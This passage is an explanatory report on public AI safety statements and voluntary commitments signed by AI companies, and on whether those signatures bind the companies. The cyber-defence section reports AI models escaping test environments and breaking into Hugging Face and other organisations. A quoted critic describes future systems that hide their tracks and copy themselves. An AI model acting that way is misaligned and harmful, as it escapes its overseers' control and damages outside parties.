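# Corporate signatures on AI safety statements: do they bind the companies that sign?

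## What AI companies have signed, and what they used the signatures for

Since March 2023, AI companies, their chief executives and their staff have signed many public statements about the dangers of AI and what to do about them. One is a single sentence. Others contain pages of numbered promises to a government, and six companies signed another of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. In several of the best-known statements, the signers promise nothing, so readers need to check whether a company made a promise before judging whether it kept its word.

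Whether a statement contains a commitment matters, and so does who signed it. A commitment is a sentence in which the signer promises to do something, or refrain from something, itself. A personal signature comes from an individual, even if a job title and employer appear beside the name. A company signature comes from someone with authority to sign for the company as a legal body. A company can also endorse a text by announcing its support for what other people signed. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in July 2026 for Pacing the Frontier, a letter in which 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build ways of slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

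### Four kinds of text

The texts fall into four kinds, depending on who has to act afterwards: warnings, requests to governments, commitments about the signer's own conduct, and codes with legal effect. In practice, they differ in whether they have a breach condition, meaning an observable fact that would show that the signer had broken the promise.

A warning describes a danger without committing its signers to any action. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, on the risk of human extinction. It contains no condition that a signer could breach, so a signer could start training the world's largest model the next day without contradicting it.

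A request to governments is addressed to someone other than the companies that sign it. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models (models that anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines). The signers cannot break the letter because it does not commit them to do anything.

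Commitments differ from statements because they can specify what would count as a breach. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published on 21 May 2024, companies promised, among other things, not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below set limits. Much of the evidence needed to detect a breach, however, is inside the company.

The fourth kind is rare. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where the conditions for breach are based on a statute. The code is a voluntary tool for meeting duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025) by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The European Commission published the list of signatories in August 2025.

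Some texts fall between these categories. The pause letter of March 2023 was a request mainly to AI companies and only secondarily to governments, and a few of its signers ran AI companies. OpenAI's cyber-defence letter of August 2026 lists things that "frontier AI companies" should do, and several of those companies signed it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first statement was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. It was dated 22 March 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key actor, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if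 the labs did not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect most AI research or any system already on the market.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter when it reached the press, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The number of signatories later passed 31,000.

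With its fixed period, its named model and its demand for verification, the pause letter has most of the parts of a breach condition. What it lacks is a promise to attach them to. The signers asked for a pause by all labs together, and none of them undertook to stop alone if the others carried on. Mostaque could sign it and Stability AI could go on training models, and nobody could have accused him of breaking his word. (Stability AI was best known for an image generator, so it probably had little to pause.)

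The letter also used OpenAI's own words as leverage. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they added computing power. The letter quoted this, agreed with it, and added, "That point is now."

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign the letter calling for a pause, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement had little room for more nuance but dropped the call for a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed the statement, as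 did Mostaque, who had signed the earlier letter too. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed.

The center, a non-profit that works on large-scale risk from AI, said it wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The sentence fits that purpose, and heads of competing labs could all agree to it because it doesn't name who should do the mitigating or give a date or method. The list shows people with job titles beside them ("CEO, OpenAI"), and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. That procedure establishes that Altman signed, but not that OpenAI did. The press release also pointed out that leaders from Meta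 had not signed.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, companies began to sign in their own names. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the US government. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. On 12 September the White House (2023) announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

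There are eight commitments. In plain words, the companies said they would:

1. test new models for dangers, using both staff and outside experts who deliberately try to make the model do harm (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against intruders and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
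5. develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognise AI-made audio and images;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments differ a good deal in how easily anyone could show that a company had broken them. The sixth requires a company to publish a report for every significant new public release in scope, including the safety evaluations it ran, so anyone can see a breach if a model is released without a report. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove a company had failed to do this. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the signers in *Do AI Companies Make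 Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, but found no criteria in the text that could be clearly judged as met or unmet, and had to write thirty yes-or-no indicators of their own.

The scope clause determines which models the promises cover, and it changed between the first round and the second. In the July version, which OpenAI reproduced, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as the reference. In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the threshold is the signing company's own most advanced model.

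Under the July wording, a company whose best model trails well behind the leaders could release improved models for years without the model-specific commitments ever applying, as long as none overtook the industry's best. Under the September wording, they apply as soon as the company makes a model better than its own previous best. Neither wording covers a cheaper model that falls short of the company's flagship. It is also unclear whether "current" in the July text refers to the best models of 2023 or to the best at the time of each new release. If it means the latter, the commitments might never apply to a company in second place. The September text also added that red-teaming and information sharing would be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, so a company's own contracts can limit what it has to share.

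The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit. Sixteen organisations signed, nine of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates the eight White House commitments almost word for word as "current best practices",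 so companies in South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China took on a list that the US government had drawn up with American companies.

The new element was the safety framework, a document in which a company states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Each signer promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company must set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduces it. It must explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples. It must also check how close its models are to the thresholds and name the safeguards it will use to keep them below, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding the weights more tightly. Finally, it must say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway.

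For example, a company might write that it would be intolerable for a model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It then tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company adds safeguards and tests again, and it continues with development or release only if it judges the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds, the signers "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was the strongest promise AI companies had made together up to then. It covers development as well as release, which matters because a company can do a great deal with a model it never sells. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety, singled out the commitment to halt models for praise.

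To prove that a company had broken this promise, an outsider would have to show that the company believed the risk exceeded its threshold and went ahead anyway. The threshold and, usually, the release are public, but the company chooses the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A footnote requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should assess it. Signers may withhold details from the public where publication would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They also reserved the right to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, so a company that raises its threshold in good time and explains why has arguably kept its promise.

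| Text | Date | Who signed | What the signers promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Persons, eventually more than 31,000 | Nothing; they asked all labs for a six-month pause |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Persons, more than 350 at launch | Nothing |
| 2023 White House commitments | 21 July 2023, 12 September 2023, July 2024 | 16 companies, in rounds of seven, eight and one | Testing, security, reporting and research, until regulation arrives |
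| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024; more signers February 2025 | 16 companies, then 20 | A published safety framework; no model whose risks stay above its thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Signatory list August 2025 | Companies | A way of meeting duties under the AI Act |
| Open-weights letter | 24 July 2026 | Companies, 235 by early August | Nothing; they asked US policymakers for support and restraint |
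| Cyber-defence letter | 27 August 2026 | More than 100 companies | No measurable promise; they listed tasks for all organisations, themselves included |

### What "binding" can mean

People who argue about whether such texts are binding often mean different things by the word. A text is legally binding if a court or regulator can order a company to comply or penalise it for a breach. On their face, the White House and Seoul commitments are not legally binding. Both are voluntary by their own terms, and Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance.

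A promise can still bind a company internally when the company makes it somebody's job, with a procedure and a budget, so that breaking it means overruling a colleague or switching off a control. The Seoul signers also promised to do this, by developing internal accountability and governance frameworks and assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". The White House commitment on model weights works the same way if a company carries it out, because once only certain employees can open the files, the promise no longer depends on anyone remembering it. Outsiders can rarely see whether companies have done any of this.

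Most defenders of voluntary pledges rely on reputational binding, in which a company that breaks its pledge pays no fine but loses trust, staff, customers or political goodwill. The security firm NCC Group described the Seoul text in these terms, as "a public statement of intent - a promise" and not regulation or legislation. A company suffers these losses only if somebody notices the breach and can show it, so a vague promise is weak in the reputational sense too, even when thousands of people have read it. The White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing.

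### What the companies used the signatures for

Companies seldom explain in full why they sign, so one has to work from timing, wording and who else is on the list.

In 2023 the White House and OpenAI openly connected the voluntary commitments with regulation. The White House called them "an important bridge to government action", and Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said they contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws. VentureBeat noted that they arrived just ahead of a Senate effort on AI legislation planned for that autumn. A company that writes down its practices just before lawmakers start work offers them a first draft, probably one it can easily comply with. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* remarked that the signers may already have been following most of the list. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security,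 in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The US executive order on AI that followed was part of what was supposed to replace them, but it was later rescinded while the commitments stayed in place.

The open-weights letter was an attempt to prevent a regulation. It was prompted by the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports followed that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The signers, led by Nvidia and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), asked policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation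 tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but conceded that unlawful extraction from closed models was a fair concern. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an argument against any government instinct to limit open models on safety grounds, and the text supports his reading. The signers admit that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argue that closed models fail too and that a model is safer when more people examine it.

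A month later, on 27 August, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* with the names of more than 100 organisations. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, taking more than 17,000 actions in the process. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during a test, and Meta reported something similar, according to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times. The day before publishing the letter, OpenAI said in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* covered the two events together.

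The letter's signers warn that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, and they blame old bugs, excessive permissions, unpatched software and underfunded security teams. They do not mention Hugging Face, or any case of a developer losing control of its own model during a test. They say frontier AI companies should provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, and make AI agents' identities traceable, but they give no sums or dates and say nothing about containing models under test. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) found banks and insurers among the more than 100 companies that signed. A list that long was probably in preparation before that week, and old bugs really are how attackers get in, so calling the letter a diversion would be too simple. But OpenAI put its name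 to the letter after an admission about its own conduct, and the letter places the duty to act on everybody.

Some signers also used their signatures to reach customers. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, published the day the letter came out, Frank (2026) explained his security firm's decision. He said that signing gave the firm three responsibilities: to strengthen its own defences, to help others with serious weaknesses, and to share practical tools. These go beyond what the letter strictly requires of anyone, and they show how a signer can turn a general appeal into a commitment by restating it in the first person. Frank also describes the kind of product SpecterOps sells and mentions its place in OpenAI's partner programme for cyber defence, and the page ends with an invitation to book a demo. OpenAI may have expected signers to use the letter for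 promotion, since it tells organisations on the sign-up form that they will appear by name only, without a logo.

Observers have suggested commercial motives for signing since the first texts appeared. In July 2023, EDRM's *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI from OpenAI* (2023) predicted that more companies would sign, if only to claim that their technology was now on the level of the first seven. Eight more signed within two months, which fits the prediction but doesn't prove the motive, since the White House was recruiting them. NCC Group expected the Seoul text to help signers retain customer confidence. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy, on the reasoning that a product dangerous enough to end humanity must be powerful. This doesn't explain the whole list, which included professors of pandemics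 and climate science with no model to sell, but it may describe some of the executives. Some may also have signed to help with recruitment, because a lab that competes for researchers gains something from appearing beside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but this is a guess about motives.

The open-weights letter is the clearest example of companies using signatures against each other, or at least of a missing signature being used against a company. PPC Land counted 77 signatory organisations at the launch, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its own closed ones. Amodei replied on 27 July in a post from Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He agreed with much of the letter, including its points on competition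 and customer control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might let someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, whereas the signers wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

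Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggested that how a company makes money helps predict its side on open-weight AI. Nvidia sells chips, which every additional model needs, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it can run. That pattern doesn't fit OpenAI, which earns its money much as Anthropic does but signed anyway. One possible explanation is that the wording committed signers to nothing, so OpenAI could sign without releasing any weights and avoid the accusation that Anthropic was answering that same Monday. In August the two companies were on the same list of signers again, asking governments to get capable defensive AI, which both companies sell, to hospitals and water utilities.

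## Three views of what a signature does

People who follow these texts disagree about how signing one affects a company. Sceptics think signing has very little effect, because a company keeps a promise only until keeping it becomes expensive. Defenders of voluntary pledges think signing restrains a company even without a penalty, since customers, staff, rivals and lawmakers can all use the text later. Others think the effect depends on whether an outsider can check the promise or punish a breach. Several writers hold parts of more than one view.

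### Signing changes little

The sceptics' main argument is about competition. Brittney Gallagher makes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks how AI companies change and break their own safety policies. A company that pauses loses ground to competitors that don't, she writes, and the pressure to weaken a promise grows as the commercial stakes rise. She doesn't think the people involved are negligent. Companies write the rules and judge their own compliance, and she considers it predictable that they seem to put the release first when a safety commitment conflicts with releasing a model.

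In July 2024, as Gallagher recounts, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies, a common name for safety frameworks, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training runs cost billions of dollars, which come from investors and from the companies that supply computing power. Hermle and Leicht expected neither group to tolerate a promise that reduces returns. Leaders' good intentions don't help much, since a company that loses its funding can no longer compete at the frontier. The prediction gained support in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the policy, said that the pressure had been real.

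Companies could escape this pressure if they all slowed down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains why that is hard. If there are two labs, the one that carries on wins customers and the lead if the other slows down, and avoids falling behind if the other carries on too. Carrying on is the better choice in both cases, so both labs carry on, even if both would have preferred that neither did. A signature changes none of this unless a company loses something by breaking it. Axios also puts the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%, so many people outside the labs have money at stake in the race. And companies that try to agree among themselves to slow down may run into competition law, a problem that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised in a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026).

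Sceptics also object to the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, commented on the Pacing the Frontier letter clause by clause, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reprinted the comments with replies. Soares's sharpest criticism is of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of current problems, such as models that escape a test environment and hack a company, while signers are thinking of future systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves and eventually crowd out humanity. Both groups could approve of the phrase, even though the readers would have better security in mind and the signers would want nobody to build such systems.

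He called "may need" and "pace" weasel words. He considers security measures futile once AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest, and he asked how more oversight would solve the problem. He wanted the signers to replace the clause containing these phrases with a statement that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that this version was better but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had included the word "stop". He regards the ambiguity over "emerging risks" as deliberate and correct. If drafters have to remove whatever some signers would refuse, the final text contains only what everybody already accepted, and signing it requires nobody to change. This supports the sceptics' view, probably more than either man intended. But Soares welcomed the letter as progress, and a request to a government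 needs precise wording less than a promise does.

Vagueness matters more in the White House accord, where the signers describe their own conduct. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define safety for themselves and sets out no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the signers left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way of measuring them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of generative AI, pointed out that the accord contains nothing about a slowdown, which AI companies had been urging a couple of weeks earlier.

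The argument from competition depends on the assumption that keeping a safety promise costs money, which may not be true. Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment and safety even by their own selfish standards, and that more of this work would increase their sales. Where he is right, a company has no commercial reason to drop the promise. A sceptic can answer that the company would then have done the work without signing anything, which outsiders will find hard to refute. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face hack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. This also weakens the argument from competition, because it suggests that a lab can sometimes afford to slow down alone. But Altman credited the hack, so the pause doesn't show that a signature did anything.

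### Signing constrains

Officials in the Trump administration have defended self-policing mostly by assertion. Trump said before the accord was signed that "self-regulation is very important", and afterwards that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026). Earlier that month, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks put the responsibility for safety on developers and said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

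Their supporters in the press develop the argument further. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, argues that the market will provide enforcement, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and a backlash from investors. Townhall's *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* (2026) agrees with Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, that nobody should trust tech billionaires to write the safety rules, but argues that competition makes trust unnecessary. Elon Musk said the companies would be "grading each other's homework", and the article predicts that they will find each other's weaknesses and any corners that have been cut. It argues that the largest companies would dominate any government regulator.

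Townhall is openly partisan, but most defenders of pledges also rely on reputational pressure, which works only on conduct that outsiders can see. Musk's graders would need access to each other's models and test results. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed the break-ins. Rivals may also go easy on one another, since a scandal at one company makes regulation of all of them more likely.

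Sceptics expect investors to punish a delay, while Townhall expects them to punish an accident. The same shareholder can do both. But a delay is likely to show up in the next quarter's revenue, while an accident may never happen, or its victims may not notice it. A company that can hide its breaches therefore has much less to fear from its investors than one that can't.

A signed text can also help a company's own staff. A manager can overrule an engineer's objection to a launch as just her opinion, but if she can point to a sentence the company signed, the manager has to explain why it doesn't apply. Mowshowitz urges employees of AI companies to organise and speak up now, because he expects them to lose their leverage over time. One of his readers cited as a precedent the OpenAI employees who successfully pressed the board to bring back Sam Altman. The same reader doubted that Pacing the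 Frontier would work, because it addresses the US government and not the signers' own managers. The reader compared it with physicists' opposition to nuclear weapons, which had little political influence even though physicists had built the weapons. The OpenAI case shows that staff can change a board's decision, but it concerned who would run the company, and employees may be less united about delaying a product.

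Promises with a trigger may help staff in a more ordinary way. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even preliminary policies like Anthropic's reduced risk by creating urgency around protective measures and making a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready in time. If a company has promised to secure its weights before its models reach a certain level of capability, the security team can tell the finance department that the next launch will stop unless the team gets more money. Anthropic's later retreat counts against the claim about pausing, but the promise may still have created urgency while it stood.

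Rivals may also learn something from signatures. Mowshowitz wrote that Pacing the Frontier raised his hopes, partly because of its likely impact and partly because he had learned that such a letter could attract so much support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for the scenario *AI 2027*, made his probabilities for how the world will handle advanced AI more optimistic. He called the numbers guesses and said the revision also reflected other evidence from the previous two months.

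Neither man's optimism shows that the letter constrained anybody. If the signers already wanted a way to slow down, the letter revealed their wishes without changing them. Revealing them can still matter when each lab would prefer to slow down if the others did, and carries on only because it assumes they won't. Signatures can then help each lab learn what the others want. In a prisoner's dilemma this information is useless, because a lab gains by carrying on even when it is certain that the others will slow down. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", which fits the first case, but a chief executive risks little by saying so.

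Defenders' best evidence is legislation. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California and New York have since passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require frontier developers to publish and follow their frameworks. Gallagher explains that legislators could only pass laws that built on what the industry already did. The accord's signers allowed for something similar, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Another of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, finds public letters useful because they give politicians cover to act.

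A voluntary pledge can apparently help bring about a law or help a government avoid passing one. Christiano did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, but the worry is that governments will. One participant in the online discussion *You can still have the RSP commitment rule be a foundation* feared that supporters privately describe these policies as strong commitments that will inspire strong regulation, while the published versions are weak and give policymakers an overly rosy picture. Trump presented the accord while dismissing calls for formal regulation, and Marcus's mocking summary of it began, "We agree not to be regulated."

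### Signing constrains only when someone can check or enforce it

People who take this view first ask what an outsider could do with the text. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former staff member of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) applies that committee's standard to the accord. When CFIUS makes an agreement with a company to reduce a national security risk, the law requires the agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

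The accord's signers "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former CFIUS negotiator writes that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" at once, because they are unfalsifiable. A chief executive whose company never hires an outside auditor can still truthfully say he believes companies should hire one. If he had written that his company will hire an auditor by a certain date, anyone who knew it had none by then could accuse him of breaking his word. The signers use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards. They have since moved some way towards checkable promises, agreeing on 3 December 2026 to a first set of dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

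Wang and colleagues drew similar lessons from the 2023 White House commitments. They want commitments to include a specific goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also want governments to fit commitments to each signer's business, since some companies promised to guard model weights although they largely don't develop models. They suggest that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did about each commitment and whether it differed from what they would have done anyway. These reports would provide evidence on the sceptics' suspicion that companies promise only what they already do, although the companies would be reporting on themselves.

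Checking that a company meets a standard is not enough if the standard is weak. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Gallagher, who shares the sceptics' diagnosis, likewise argues that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding framework will probably report that it complied. She contrasts this with financial auditing in the United States, where an independent board, rather than each company, writes the accounting standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, has argued on the other side that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for the government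 to set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the methods.

People who hold this view agree with the sceptics that a company under commercial pressure will tend to abandon a promise nobody can check, however sincere its founders were, but they differ on the remedy. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone, which suggests that the same requirements might have held if its competitors had faced them too. Amodei has come to a similar position. According to Nautilus, he wrote in September 2026 that the most effective approach would be to regulate all frontier AI companies in the United States and require transparency and outside audits.

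Defenders of pledges also have some valid points. An auditor or a court needs a standard to apply, and a signed text can supply one before any legislature has acted. Loss of reputation is a real penalty when people can see the breach. Wang and colleagues also grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue goals other than minimising their legal risk.

This view risks becoming true by definition. Whenever a company keeps a promise, one can usually find a journalist or employee who might have noticed a breach and call that person the check. A fair test would identify the checker beforehand and compare promises that outsiders can check with promises they can't. The White House commitments allow a rough version of this test, because one can compare the promise to publish reports on new models with the promise to guard the model weights, which is harder for outsiders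 to check.

### An invented example: the price of a two-week delay

A hypothetical company earns $50 billion a year and has promised to finish a safety test before each release. Finishing the test would delay its next model by two weeks. The company earns about $1.92 billion in two weeks, and it expects the delay to cost 1% of that, or about $19.2 million.

If it skips the test, it thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will catch it. It would then pay a fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation under California's law, and suffer some loss of reputation. Call that loss R. On average, then, breaking the promise costs half of $1 million plus R, and keeping the promise pays only if

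0.5 × ($1 million + R) > $19.2 million,

which means that R has to exceed about $37.4 million. In general, R must be greater than C / p − F, where C is the cost of delay, p is the chance of detection and F is the fine.

The fine hardly matters here because it adds an average of $0.5 million to the cost of a breach, under 3% of the cost of the delay. The reputational loss needed to make waiting worthwhile is less than 0.1% of annual revenue. If a scandal drove away customers worth 1% of annual revenue, or $500 million, the company would do much better to wait. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

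| Invented case | Cost of delay | Chance of detection | Fine | Reputational loss above which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $19.2 million | 50% | $1 million | $37.4 million |
| Delay costs 10% of two weeks' revenue | $191.8 million | 50% | $1 million | $382.6 million |
| Outsiders can rarely show a breach | $19.2 million | 5% | $1 million | $382.6 million |
| Rivals delay too, so the cost falls to 0.2% | $3.8 million | 50% | $1 million | $6.7 million |
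| An outside auditor checks every release | $19.2 million | 95% | $1 million | $19.2 million |
| The fine is 0.1% of annual revenue | $19.2 million | 50% | $50 million | None needed |

Sceptics would say that the starting figures make the pledge look stronger than it is. A company that falls behind may lose far more than 1% of two weeks' revenue. Vague wording also lowers the chance of detection, even when the release is public, because nobody can show that the promise covered it. Making the delay ten times as expensive has the same effect as making detection ten times less likely.

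Defenders of pledges would put the reputational loss from a breach in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They could add that companies lose less by delaying if their signatures persuade rivals to wait too. Those who want enforcement would focus on the chance of detection and the size of the fine. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of about $38.4 million would make the promise worth keeping even if nobody but the regulator cared about the breach.

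The calculation leaves out the harm an unsafe model might do and the possibility that managers keep promises because they think they should. It also relies on the company's own estimates, so a manager who wants to release the model could skew any of the four numbers.

Evidence on four questions can narrow the disagreement. The first is whom a signature binds, since a company can more easily disown a promise that only its chief executive signed. The second is who can enforce the promise, which affects both the fine for breaking it and the chance of being caught. The third is whether companies have kept the promises they made. The fourth is whether signing changed their decisions about releases and spending, since a company can keep a promise without changing anything if it promised only what it already planned to do.

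## Does a chief executive's signature commit the company?

A company can act only through people, so it commits itself when someone with the authority to do so signs on its behalf. A chief executive often has that authority, but she doesn't use it every time she signs her name.

### Who can sign for a company

American law distinguishes two kinds of authority. A person has actual authority when the company has given her permission to act for it. The board may have passed a resolution allowing her to sign a particular contract, or the permission may be implied by her job, as a head of purchasing has permission to buy supplies. A person has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the company. That belief must rest on something the company did, such as giving her the title of chief executive, and not just on her own claim to speak for it. A court can then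 hold the company to what she signed even if the board had privately told her not to sign.

A chief executive usually has authority over ordinary business, such as supply contracts, but selling the whole company needs the board's approval. A promise to publish a report on each new AI model looks like ordinary business, while a promise to stop developing the company's main product probably doesn't. An outsider who relied on the chief executive's word alone for the second kind of promise would be taking a risk.

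Suppose Jane Smith, the chief executive of an invented company called Example AI, signs an office lease and an open letter. The lease names Example AI as the tenant, and she signs below the company's name, on a line reading "By: Jane Smith, Chief Executive Officer", so Example AI owes the rent. On the open letter, she appears as "Jane Smith, CEO, Example AI". Her title there identifies her and shows why her opinion might matter, but nothing in the letter makes Example AI a party to it. Some open letters include a note that affiliations are for identification only, but readers should usually assume this even without the note.

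The board of Example AI could still adopt the letter afterwards by announcing that the company stands behind it. This is similar to what lawyers call ratification, in which a company accepts a deal that somebody made for it without permission. But the company would take on only what the letter contains, which is just an opinion if the letter contains no promise.

### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

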